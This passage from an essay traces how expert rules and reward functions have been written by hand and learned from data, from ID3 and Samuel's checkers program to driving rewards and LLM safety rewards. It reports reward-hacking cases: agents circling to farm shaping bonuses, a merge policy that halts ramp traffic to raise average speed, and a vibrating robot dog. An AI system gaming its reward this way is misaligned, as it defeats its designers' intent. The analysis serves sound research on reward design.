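Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, thought that knowledge engineers were asking experts for the wrong thing. An expert training an apprentice spends little time stating rules and much more presenting well-chosen examples. Michie's laboratory had also tested how complex a skill could become before experts could no longer explain it, and he reported that they reached this limit surprisingly soon. But he found that an expert had "no trouble in knowing what low-level measurements are relevant", although the expert also named some that later proved unnecessary.

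The computer scientist Ross Quinlan wrote ID3, the best-known program for learning from such examples. In *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986), he estimated that interviews with experts typically yielded a few rules per person per day, while a complex task might need thousands. ID3 instead uses examples to build a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next. At every step it picks the feature that most reduces uncertainty about the example's class.

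Quinlan's example has 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for some activity and five unsuitable. ID3 measures the uncertainty in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss:

−(9/14) × log₂(9/14) − (5/14) × log₂(5/14) = 0.940

Now it tries dividing the mornings by outlook. All four overcast mornings are suitable, so their uncertainty is zero. Two of the five sunny mornings are suitable, and so are three of the five rainy ones, which leaves 0.971 bits in each group. The average is

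(4/14) × 0 + (5/14) × 0.971 + (5/14) × 0.971 = 0.694

Testing the outlook therefore reduces uncertainty by 0.246 bits. Humidity would reduce it by 0.151, wind by 0.048 and temperature by 0.029, so ID3 tests outlook first. It then repeats the calculation within each group, where humidity is enough to classify the sunny mornings and wind the rainy ones. The finished tree never uses temperature, although a person had chosen to record it.

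Quinlan tried ID3 on a chess ending with a king and rook against a king and knight. The program had to recognize positions where the knight's side was about to lose. He described the positions with 49 features, and ID3 built a tree from 715 examples in 34 seconds. His equally accurate handwritten program took months to write and ran five times more slowly. The 34 seconds don't include the human work of devising the features, as Michie acknowledges. The comparison therefore fairly measures how much faster it is to learn the rules than to write them, but not how long the whole system takes to build.

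When Michie's colleagues showed the tree to a chess master, he could make no sense of it. Quinlan called the lack of familiar material in such trees the chief obstacle to building large expert systems by induction, which means learning rules from examples. Having people first divide the task into smaller questions partly solved the problem. In one case, this replaced a large, incomprehensible tree with nine small ones that an expert could follow.

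Companies found uses for the method anyway. Langley and Simon (1995), in *Applications of Machine Learning and Rule Induction*, describe a project at American Express in Britain, where loan officers decided on applicants with borderline credit scores. The officers correctly predicted who would default at most half the time. A team led by Michie gave a learning program 1,014 past cases with 18 features each. The resulting decision tree used ten of the features, had about 20 branching points and endpoints, and made correct predictions for 70 percent of the borderline applicants. The project took less than a week and was meant only as an experiment, but the company put the tree into use immediately.

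British Petroleum used the same approach to choose the parts and dimensions of vessels that separate gas from crude oil. It obtained about 2,500 rules from 1,600 examples. XCON had roughly as many rules in 1983, by Polit's count. The British Petroleum program took ten minutes to do a job that had taken experts more than a day. Langley and Simon were collecting successes, so their cases are weak evidence of how often such projects failed. But the cases show that an expert no longer had to state each rule in a rule base of this size.

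### Why people can choose variables but not combine them

The psychologist Robyn Dawes had seen the same division in human judgement. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) argues that people are good at choosing which variables predict an outcome and at knowing whether more of each is better or worse, but poor at combining the variables. A formula that gives every variable the same weight often predicts better than experts.

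Imagine that a university department wants to predict how two applicants will do:

| | Average applicant | Typical spread | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 600 | 50 | 650 | 610 |
| Grade average | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Rating of previous college (1 to 5) | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Simply adding the raw numbers would put A ahead by 656 to 617.6, because test scores are so much larger than grades. To make the variables comparable, the department subtracts the average from each number and divides by the spread. With equal weights, the totals are then

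A = 1 − 0.5 + 0 = 0.5

B = 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2

Now suppose that records of thousands of past students show that the best weights are really 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

A = 0.5×1 − 0.3×0.5 + 0.2×0 = 0.35

B = 0.5×0.2 + 0.3×1 + 0.2×1 = 0.6

B still wins. If the three variables are unrelated, the equal-weight totals for a large group of applicants would have a correlation of 0.94 with totals calculated using the best possible weights, where 1 is perfect agreement. If good students tend to do well on all three, so that each pair of variables has a correlation of 0.3, the figure rises to 0.97. The department loses very little by not knowing the best weights, as long as it has picked the right variables and knows whether each one counts for or against an applicant.

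In one study that Dawes reviewed, students at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of other graduate students from ten measures. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades. A formula that weighted the measures equally achieved 0.60. Weights fitted to data achieved 0.57 when tested on students outside the data, slightly worse than equal weights, because weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in it. People do worse partly because they may weigh the same file differently on different days, while a formula applies the same weights every time.

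This fits the soybean results and the finding that coarser certainty factors rarely changed MYCIN's treatments. It is less reassuring for reward functions, because training drives up any feature whose weight is too high. Similarly, if applicants could easily raise their test scores by memorizing old exams, a formula with too much weight on tests would admit the wrong people.

### Samuel's checkers program

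Checkers and chess programs also exploit errors in their weights. They search for moves that lead to high-scoring positions, so if the formula overrates a type of position, the program will steer toward it. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that learned its weights while choosing moves this way.

The program usually looked at least three moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces and how freely each side could move. It then worked backwards, assuming that it would choose the move with the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent would choose the move with the lowest. Samuel first tried formulas that ignored the usual concepts of checkers, but none worked. The final list had 38 features chosen by humans. The program used 16 at a time and replaced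 those that contributed least.

To adjust the weights, the program compared the formula's score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead and carrying the result back. The second score was usually more accurate because it took account of what could happen next. Suppose the formula gives a position 4 points, 6 for mobility and −2 for weak control of the center, and looking ahead gives it 10. The formula's score was too low, so mobility probably deserves more weight and control of the center less. The program kept track of such errors over many moves before it changed a weight. It practiced against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during each game, and the copy took on the new weights once the program had proved better.

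Within 8 or 10 hours of play, Samuel's checkers program could learn to play better than he did. He gave it only the rules, a sense of direction, and a list of features he called "redundant and incomplete". It needed no labeled examples from an expert, because looking ahead supplied the corrections.

Learning could not replace the part of Samuel's written formula that set the program's goal. He fixed the rule that having more pieces than the opponent is good. He noted that if the sign of this term were reversed, the program would play to lose its pieces, and learning would only make it better at losing them.

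Samuel also found that the goal of winning was not enough. With two kings against one, nearly every move keeps a winning position, so the program's score did not favor moves that brought the win closer. He fixed this by reducing the score slightly for each move of delay, much as the discount factor γ does in modern reinforcement learning. Several early attempts at learning had failed because the program lacked this preference. The omission was a small coverage problem in a goal that seemed complete, and better weights on the other features would not have fixed it.

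### Chess from Deep Blue to Stockfish

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with a much longer formula. Its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, report in *Deep Blue* (2002) that it recognized about 8,000 patterns, from a piece on a particular square to complicated threats against a king. They set and adjusted most of the patterns' values by hand, with advice from grandmasters and some automatic tuning. This hand-written knowledge was enough to beat Kasparov when combined with a search of around 200 million positions a second.

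Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have developed since 2008, began with the same kind of formula. Its developers awarded points for features such as mobility, a safe king and pawns that no enemy pawn could stop. In 2013 they began to settle arguments about these terms with Fishtest, an online testing system. A developer who wants to add a term or change a weight submits the new version, and volunteers' computers play thousands of games between it and the current one. Fishtest stops when the results are clear enough to accept or reject the change. A version that passes in fast games usually has to pass again in slower ones.

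Developers also use Fishtest to tune weights. It shifts many weights at once by small random amounts, plays games, and moves the weights in the direction that won more often.

This makes interactions between terms much easier to manage. A developer who adds a bonus for an active rook doesn't have to predict whether it overlaps with the mobility term, because the games test the whole program. Developers can also use Fishtest to try deleting a term, and keep the shorter version if it plays no worse. XCON's engineers had to find redundant rules and side effects themselves.

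In August 2020 Stockfish gained a small neural network that evaluated positions from little more than where the pieces stood in relation to each king. The network had no features for king safety or unstoppable pawns. In 60,000 fast games against the version without it, the new program won 24,193 and lost 8,543. That is a gain of about 93 points on the Elo rating scale, where a player with a 100-point lead is expected to score about 64 percent.

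The developers kept the hand-written formula for positions in which one side was far ahead, because it was faster and precision mattered less there. As the networks improved, even this use became unnecessary, and Stockfish 16.1 dropped the formula in February 2024. The release was up to 27 Elo points stronger than its predecessor, though most of that gain probably came from better networks and search.

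Chess programs surpassed the best humans using features that experts had developed over decades, but those features held Stockfish back once it could learn its own. The old evaluation formula still helped train its replacement, because the early networks learned from scores that Stockfish's search had produced with that formula. The developers could also generate as many training positions as they needed. Learning features from a few hundred soybean plants would have been much harder for a network.

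### When the data or the features run out

Checkers and chess provide unlimited results that nobody disputes. In other fields, people have to collect the data, and they may not see the point. At a printing plant owned by R. R. Donnelley, grooves sometimes developed on the cylinders and spoiled the pages, and experts could not predict when. Technicians suggested which conditions to record, but Langley and Simon report that the technicians were reluctant to spend time on this while a machine was running well. The researchers needed examples of success as well as failure. Once the researchers had both, a learning program found rules that helped reduce the number of incidents from 384 in 1990 to 66 in 1992.

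Even plentiful data cannot make up for missing features. Bloomfield, in *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, asked why experts who cannot explain their expertise should be able to supply the right features, or an adequate set of examples. He gave Expert-Ease, a commercial relative of ID3, ten points on a graph and asked it to learn which ones lay on the line Y = X. A person would see at once that the two numbers have to match. The program could only test X and Y separately, so it divided the graph into rectangles and labeled each "yes" or "no". The rectangles classified the ten points correctly but would misclassify many others.

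Bratko and Michie, in *Some comments on rule induction*, replied that experts' ability to supply good examples was "a regular empirical finding", and cited the soybean results. Michie declared at the end of the article that he was a director of the company that sold Expert-Ease. They agreed that the program would need a feature for whether X equals Y, but pointed out that hand-written rules cannot go beyond their vocabulary either. They are right about hand-written rules, but in saying so they also concede that learning the rules does not reduce the coverage difficulty.

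Two cases in Langley and Simon's survey illustrate this. Astronomers wanted a program to tell stars from galaxies in a sky survey of nearly two billion objects. The first decision trees did badly. Their accuracy rose to 94 percent, more than the astronomers required, only after the researchers and astronomers devised better features. At a steelworks in Slovenia, a tree learned from a chemist's decisions monitored the fluid that cools and lubricates the rolling mill. It stopped working well when the factory changed the fluid and its supplier. Learning made the rules easy to replace, but new examples of the chemist's decisions were not enough to repair the tree, and the team had to go back to the chemist for new features.

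A learning program can at least expose some gaps in its features. Quinlan notes that if two examples have identical features but different answers, no rule based on those features can get both right. Either an example contains an error or a feature is missing.

We could find a missing feature in the driving reward the same way, but only if somebody judged the driving separately from the formula. A car driving at the speed limit on the hard shoulder has the same three feature values as one at the same speed in the outer lane, so no choice of weights can give them different rewards. If a person marked the first trip as dangerous and the second as safe, the conflict would show that the list needed another feature.

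## Driving and robotics: reward functions tuned by trial and error

Stockfish's developers could judge a new term by counting wins, but researchers who train cars and robots rarely have a comparable measure, because good driving has no single agreed score. They usually write a reward by hand, watch what the trained policy does, and change the reward until the behavior looks acceptable.

In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) checked what this process had produced. They collected 19 papers from before 2022 that applied reinforcement learning to driving, including every one they could find from leading robotics and machine learning venues. They examined ten closely. Only one described its setup completely, so they wrote to the researchers for the missing details.

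The review applied eight checks to the rewards. A reward that fails any of the first five is faulty, while failing any of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What it looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Payment for a way of driving, not for outcomes | 13 of 19 clearly had such terms |
| Preference order | A worse trip scoring higher than a better one | 7 of 9 preferred a crash to staying parked |
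| Risk tolerance | Accepting more crashes than people would | 9 of 9 |
| Loopholes | Bad behavior that the reward encourages | No catastrophic cases, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes that matter but don't count | 10 of 10, by the reviewers' own list |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same thing | No count |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the policy looks right | 8 of 8 teams that described their process |
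| Incomplete description | Details missing from the paper | 9 of 10 |

The result for shaping matters most to the comparison with expert systems. Thirteen of these rewards encouraged driving habits, such as staying near the center of the lane, not changing lanes or steering straight ahead. These are rules about how to drive, written as numbers, even though the case for rewards was that they describe what people want and leave the how to training. Like other rules, they have exceptions. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. One team noticed that its cars could not take the best line around a track because the reward kept them in the middle.

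### How many crashes a reward accepts

Imagine a reward of +1 for each kilometer driven and −50 for each crash, with nothing for staying parked. If a car crashes once every k kilometers, its average reward per kilometer is

1 − 50/k

Driving scores higher than staying parked, which scores 0, only if the car averages more than 50 kilometers between crashes. A car that crashes every 40 kilometers averages −0.25 per kilometer, while one that crashes every 100 averages +0.5. An engineer who wants the car to stay parked unless it can go a million kilometers between crashes has to set the crash penalty at a million.

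The length of the trip matters too. Crashing halfway through a 10-kilometer trip earns 5 − 50 = −45, which is worse than staying parked, but crashing halfway through a 120-kilometer trip earns 60 − 50 = +10, which is better than staying parked.

Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine rewards that had enough detail, and compared the results with collisions reported to the police in the United States. As a low standard, they took the crash rate of drivers aged 16 and 17 and multiplied it by 37 to estimate the rate when those drivers are drunk. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would have favored driving with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that estimated rate.

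One of the nine came from a racing video game, where crashes injure no one. The reviewers also added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the projects used discounting during training. Neither difference comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

Small penalties have a practical purpose, because every policy crashes a lot early in training and a realistic penalty may teach the car never to move. *DriveMind* (2025) describes this happening with two of the methods it compares with its own. Their rewards contained only penalties, and the cars stayed near zero speed. Among the other rival methods, a richer hand-written reward got the car moving but left it swerving around the center of the lane, and a reward with large safety penalties made it too cautious. Knox and colleagues accept that the problem is real, but think it should be handled in training, without changing the definition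 of good driving. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

Hand-written driving rewards remain common. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists many kinds of terms, including bonuses for each moment without a collision and penalties for jerky steering. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds up progress along the lane, speed, a penalty for distance from the lane's center, and a final bonus for finishing or penalty for crashing. The lane-center term is the kind of shaping Knox and colleagues warned about, and progress and speed mostly measure the same thing.

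Some newer designs separate the parts of the reward more carefully. *CRAFT* (2026) uses a detailed reward for progress, route, traffic rules and collisions, and a deliberately sparse one focused on safety. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes hand-weighted rewards alongside reward models, which researchers use for qualities that are hard to write as fixed rules.

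### Wrong features do more harm than wrong weights

The review found faults by reading reward functions. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested how such faults affect training. They defined a true reward for each of four simulated tasks and trained policies on nine flawed versions of those rewards.

In one task, cars join a highway from a ramp. The true reward depends on average commute time, but the flawed version uses average speed. Policies with small neural networks let the car merge. Larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which raised average speed because the many cars already on the highway didn't have to slow down. Average commute time also rose, because the people on the ramp never reached the highway.

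Four of the nine flawed rewards had the right features but the wrong weights, and only one of these led to worse results as the networks grew. The other five measured the wrong thing, left something out, or looked at only part of the road, and four of them led to worse results. This is like the finding that the content of MYCIN's rules mattered more than their exact certainty factors. But nine cases are not many, and in an arcade game a badly weighted reward also did harm once training ran longer.

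The merging example also shows why trial and error can be misleading. An engineer who tested the speed reward with a small network would have seen cars merge properly and kept the reward.

### Rewards that suit only one learning program

For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92 percent had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then tested the consequences on a small task in which an agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

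A reward for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues tried 5,196 such rewards with the same learning algorithm and ranked them by the true score they produced, first with the discount factor γ at 0.99 and then at 0.8. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, so how well a reward did in one setting barely predicted how well it did in the other. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. When the researchers compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written, the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

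These figures may exaggerate the problem, because if many reward functions do about equally well, chance will change their ranking. But some of the differences were very large. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was both fed and watered, and −1 in every other state. In a thousand further runs, it did at least four times as well with γ at 0.8 as at 0.99.

An engineer who adjusts a weight is therefore also fitting it to the learning algorithm. MYCIN had a similar problem when Victor Yu fitted his certainty factors to the program's 0.2 cutoff, but it was milder because the cutoff stayed fixed, while researchers often change their learning algorithms.

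Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people spend an hour each writing rewards for the grid while thinking aloud. Every algorithm on offer could learn from the true score alone, but 97 percent of the participants added hints. Of the final rewards, 83 percent led to the right behavior when food and water were in neighboring corners, but only 47 percent did when the two were in opposite corners.

The main cause was that people judged one step at a time, whereas training maximizes the total. One participant reasoned that being fed and watered is best, being hungry and thirsty is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. This led to the following reward:

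| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Each number looks reasonable. But an agent that stands by the water and drinks forever earns 0.3 at every step. Suppose the food is nine steps away. On a lucky trip the agent walks there without getting thirsty, eats for about ten steps until thirst strikes, and walks back hungry and thirsty:

9×0.3 + 10×1 − 0.35 − 9×1 = 3.35

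The trip takes 29 steps, and staying by the water for that long earns 8.7, so the best policy is never to eat. If the food is only three steps away, the trip takes 17 steps and earns 7.55, compared with 5.1 for staying put, so eating is better. A participant who tested only this easier layout would see nothing wrong.

About 83 percent of participants weighed states this way, and only 30 percent mentioned how rewards accumulate. Twenty-two participants tried several reward functions and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had abandoned another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

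Most participants were graduate students, and seven were undergraduates. They had one hour and one toy task, so the study is weak evidence about engineers who spend months on a car. But half of the participants got the reward wrong, even though a reward with four numbers and a known true score is about as easy to write as a reward can be.

### Hints that cannot change the best policy

People add hints because a reward that arrives only at the end of a task is hard to learn from. By the time Knox and colleagues did their review, researchers had known for more than two decades how to add them safely.

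The danger was already familiar in 1998, when Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. Klassen (2016) recounts in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point.

Suppose an agent gets 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step, and the engineer adds a bonus of 3 points for each step toward the goal. A step forward then earns −1 + 3 = 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can gain 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and can repeat this indefinitely. If the engineer also subtracts 3 points for each step away from the goal, the same pair of steps totals 2 − 4 = −2 points, the same as without the bonus and penalty.

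Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this into a general rule. The engineer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, for how promising it looks. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three steps, starting at s0, the extras add up to

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] = γ³Φ(s3) − Φ(s0)

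The terms in the middle cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the first term on the right shrinks toward zero as the run gets longer, if the potentials have upper and lower limits. That leaves −Φ(s0), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change. For tasks that end, *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the final situations must have a potential of zero.

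Some steps around a loop may still earn a bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but no policy can raise its total by looping. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added term, unless it only rescales the whole reward, can change the best policy in some environment, so using one safely requires knowing more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later worked out the full set of safe changes for a given task.

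The lane-center penalty could take this form. Suppose the potential is −0.1 for each meter from the center, with no discounting. A car that swerves two meters to avoid a pedestrian loses 0.2 points and regains them when it returns to the center. If the same penalty were applied at every step instead, the car would lose 10 points by spending 50 steps two meters from the center.

This largely removes the interaction difficulty for hints, because a bad hint can slow training but can't change which policy is best. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that the potentials work like initial guesses about how good each situation is. The learner corrects these guesses from experience, whereas a wrong rule in XCON stayed wrong until somebody changed it.

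The guarantee covers only the hints. A crash penalty of 50 is part of the true reward, so no potential will correct it if it is wrong. Potentials also take work to choose, since the speed of learning depends on them. Jeon, Heim and colleagues tested the method on a walking robot in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, and they call designing and tuning rewards the main challenge in building such systems. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight papers that used shaping, and found that none of the papers separated its hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe.

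### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the person who writes a reward will leave things out. The robot treats the written reward as evidence about what its designer wanted, and takes into account where the designer expected the reward to be used.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers dirt paths to grass. The test maps have only dirt and grass, so the designer doesn't think to account for lava in the reward function. When the robot later encounters lava, it may drive straight through if it optimizes the reward function as written.

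The method assumes that people tend to write rewards that work well on the maps they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how well the written reward's behavior scores under the true reward on those maps, and β is how good the person is at designing rewards. The robot uses this to infer which true rewards are likely. A true reward with a huge penalty for lava and one with no penalty would produce the same behavior on maps without lava, so the robot assigns them equal probability.

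The robot then plans for the worst of the likely rewards. Suppose one route takes 6 steps and crosses a square of lava, another takes 10 steps on dirt, and each step subtracts 1 from the reward. A robot that takes the written reward literally gives lava a weight of 0 and chooses the short route, which scores −6 against −10 for the long one. A cautious robot allows for the possibility that the lava's true weight might be −20, 0 or 20. The short route could then score as low as −26, so the cautious robot takes the long one.

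In simulation, a robot using this method reliably avoided lava when it had a feature for each kind of terrain. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and nobody had built a lava detector. It did much worse when a classifier first labeled each square as dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to reason from the labels instead of the raw readings, which made it harder to work out which rewards were likely and how uncertain to be about them.

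This is one of the few designs that deal directly with coverage. A car tested only on roads without a hard shoulder would tend to avoid one, if its sensors could tell the shoulder from a lane. The three features in the driving reward don't distinguish between the two.

The method can make the robot too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason that it avoids lava, and they suggest that it should ask its designer instead. The method also needs a simple weighted reward and a lot of planning, and the experiments used no human designers. Booth and colleagues later provided some of the missing evidence about people. Many of their participants wrote rewards that worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one.

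### Motion from a German shepherd

Some behaviors are easier to demonstrate than to describe in a reward function. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) rewarded a simulated robot dog for moving at a commanded speed. It moved by vibrating its legs so violently that they could not risk trying the policy on a real robot.

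The usual remedy is to add penalties for everything the robot shouldn't do. One hand-written reward, used as a baseline for comparison, has 13 such style terms, for things like joint limits, rough contact with the ground and sudden changes of action. The weights run from −10 for exceeding a joint's limits to −0.00000025 for joint acceleration, a number that few experts on dogs could supply.

Escontrela and colleagues replaced all 13 terms with 4.5 seconds of motion recorded from a German shepherd. A neural network called a discriminator learns to tell the dog's movements from the robot's. It aims to output 1 for the dog and −1 for the robot, and the robot earns a style reward of

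max(0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²)

where D is the discriminator's output. A movement that passes for the dog's has D = 1 and earns 1. One that is obviously the robot's has D = −1 and earns 0. As the robot improves, the discriminator keeps training too. The total reward is 0.35 times the speed-and-turning reward plus 0.65 times the style reward.

| Reward | Speed reached when told to go 1.6 m/s | Energy cost across four speeds |
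|---|---|---|
| Speed and turning only | 1.61 m/s | 5.18 to 14.03 |
| With 13 hand-written style terms | 1.67 m/s | 1.37 to 1.54 |
| With style learned from the dog | 1.52 m/s | 0.93 to 1.12 |

Energy use here is power divided by the product of weight and speed. The vibrating policy followed its speed commands most accurately at three of the four speeds tested, so the reward worked as written. Using the dog data instead of the hand-written terms cut energy use by 21 to 32 percent but made the robot slightly less accurate. The robot also changed its gait as it sped up, as animals do, though nobody had written a term for that.

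This hybrid design avoids most of the elicitation difficulty for style because it learns style from a dog's movements, without anyone having to explain them. People still wrote the reward for speed and turning and chose the weights of 0.35 and 0.65. The comparison covers only one robot and one hand-written reward function. The method also needs an example of the right behavior, which is easy to find for walking but much harder to find for something like a car avoiding a rare kind of accident.

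### Rewards written by language models

Another response is to have a language model write the reward function. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's code, and asked for a reward function as a program. Their method trains policies on 16 candidate rewards, picks the best, and returns it to GPT-4 with a report on how each term's value changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 revised versions. The method runs five rounds from each of five fresh starts, so it tries 400 rewards for one task.

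Eureka's rewards beat the original ones, written by experienced researchers, on 83 percent of 29 robot tasks. The learning program's settings had been chosen to suit the human rewards, so the comparison, if anything, favored the researchers. Using one of Eureka's rewards and practice on easier versions of the task, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen.

Eureka automates trial and error, which Ma and colleagues describe as tedious. They also cite Booth's survey, in which 89 percent of respondents considered their own rewards suboptimal. But people must still supply a fitness function, which scores how well each policy did the task. Eureka picks rewards by this score, and the comparison with human experts uses the same one. This works for spinning a pen because the turns are easy to count. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) applies the approach to driving and also defines the best reward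 as the one whose policy gets the highest fitness score. If a policy that crashes too often can still score well, a better search will not correct that.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies what goes wrong when a language model writes the reward for small grid tasks, such as finding a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward that gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect it, much like the bicycle in 1998, and finished the task about 5 percent of the time. Other rewards didn't match the simulator, for example because they used the wrong number for an action.

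The researchers then had the model revise its rewards after short training runs, with warnings about any likely faults. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Task | No added reward | Model's first try | After revision | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (8×8) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
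| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Revision helped enormously on the first two tasks. On the other two, leaving the reward alone worked best.

Much of the improvement seems to have come from a general list of common mistakes in the prompt. Without the list or the specific warnings, revision reached only 68.6 percent on DoorKey and 11.5 percent on KeyCorridor. With the list but not the warnings, it reached 87.6 and 70.7 percent. In a stricter test, the model also had the list and a full description of the simulator on its first try. The misreadings disappeared, and across three models and two tasks, none of the six gains from revision was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People had worked out the list by studying failed rewards, but unlike most of XCON's rules, this short list served several tasks.

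Wang and colleagues did not require the model to write its hints as potentials, so Ng's guarantee does not cover the rewards. They also trained every policy with the same algorithm, so it is unclear whether these rewards would work any better with a different algorithm than the ones Booth's participants wrote.

### From objectives to weights

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) try to replace trial and error with a procedure that non-experts could follow. People list their objectives for a task and ask why each one matters until they reach the things they care about for their own sake, so "avoid traffic" might become "minimize time". They then choose a measure for each, such as trip time in seconds. This should keep the reward function from including habits like staying near the center of the lane, which nobody values in itself.

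The next step removes overlap between measurements. Someone draws a diagram of which measurements cause which others, and an algorithm picks the smallest set that accounts for everything on the list.

The last step finds the weights by asking people to choose between imaginary trips. Suppose only time and hard braking matter, and each minute subtracts 1 point. If a passenger prefers a 14-minute trip with no hard stops to a 10-minute trip with three, then three stops are worse than four extra minutes, so each stop subtracts more than 4/3 of a point. If the same passenger would accept the three stops to avoid a smooth 20-minute trip, each stop subtracts less than 10/3 points. Next, the passenger compares the three-stop trip with a smooth 17-minute trip, which splits the remaining range in half. With more terms, each answer rules out part of a larger space of possible weights, and the number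 of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of terms.

This follows the division of labor that Dawes recommended, with people choosing the variables and a formula combining them.

Shi and Knox offer theory and algorithms but no experiments, so nobody knows how well people would do with their method. The first step still depends on people listing everything they care about, so the elicitation difficulty remains. It is also easy to pick a bad measure. Their table suggests measuring collision avoidance by peak acceleration or jerk (a sudden change in acceleration), but a car that brakes hard to avoid a child would score badly on both.

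The questions could also lead to the wrong weights. The method excludes any question whose answer could contradict earlier answers, which keeps the weights consistent. But a careless early answer would permanently rule out the right weights, and no later question would reveal the mistake. People can easily weigh a few minutes against a hard stop, but to set the crash penalty they would have to decide how many minutes are worth a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, and they may be no better at that than they were at writing −50.

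## Written rules with fitted weights in language model training

A car's sensors can measure speed and distance, but not whether a driver is being considerate. Language models have made some qualities of that kind measurable, at least in text. A model can read an answer and estimate how likely it is to be judgmental, so a hand-written reward can use "is judgmental" as a feature. Someone still has to find the weights, but data can help, as it did for Samuel's checkers program.

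OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has built safety rewards this way since it launched GPT-4. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe the method fully in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They wanted a chatbot that politely refuses dangerous requests but still answers harmless ones that sound dangerous.

### From written rules to a reward

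The team started with a reward model, a neural network trained on human or AI judgments to score answers. Its training data consisted only of people's rankings of how helpful answers were and included no unsafe requests. Its scores did not separate good refusals from rude ones or from dangerous answers.

The team then added written rules. A safety policy assigns each request to one of three types of response:

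- **Hard refusal:** a brief apology and a statement that the chatbot can't help, for requests such as advice on committing a crime.
- **Soft refusal:** a sympathetic apology and gentle encouragement to seek help, for users who talk about harming themselves.
- **Comply:** a normal, helpful answer.

The researchers broke the policy down into 21 propositions, or yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology". The same proposition can count for or against an answer. For example, encouraging the user to get professional help is required in a soft refusal but unwanted in a hard one.

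A second language model, the verifier, judges whether each proposition is true of an answer. The reward uses the probability that the verifier gives to "yes" as the feature's value, such as 0.9. Five more features give the probability that the answer as a whole belongs to each of five classes, from ideal to disallowed. This makes 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for complying.

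To fit the weights, the team needed answers whose correct ranking it already knew. It had a language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 requests. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these might be a perfect refusal, two refusals with specific faults, and an answer that does what the user asked. Nobody has to rank them, because the instructions for writing them already say which is better. A program then adjusts the weights to reduce this error for every pair of answers:

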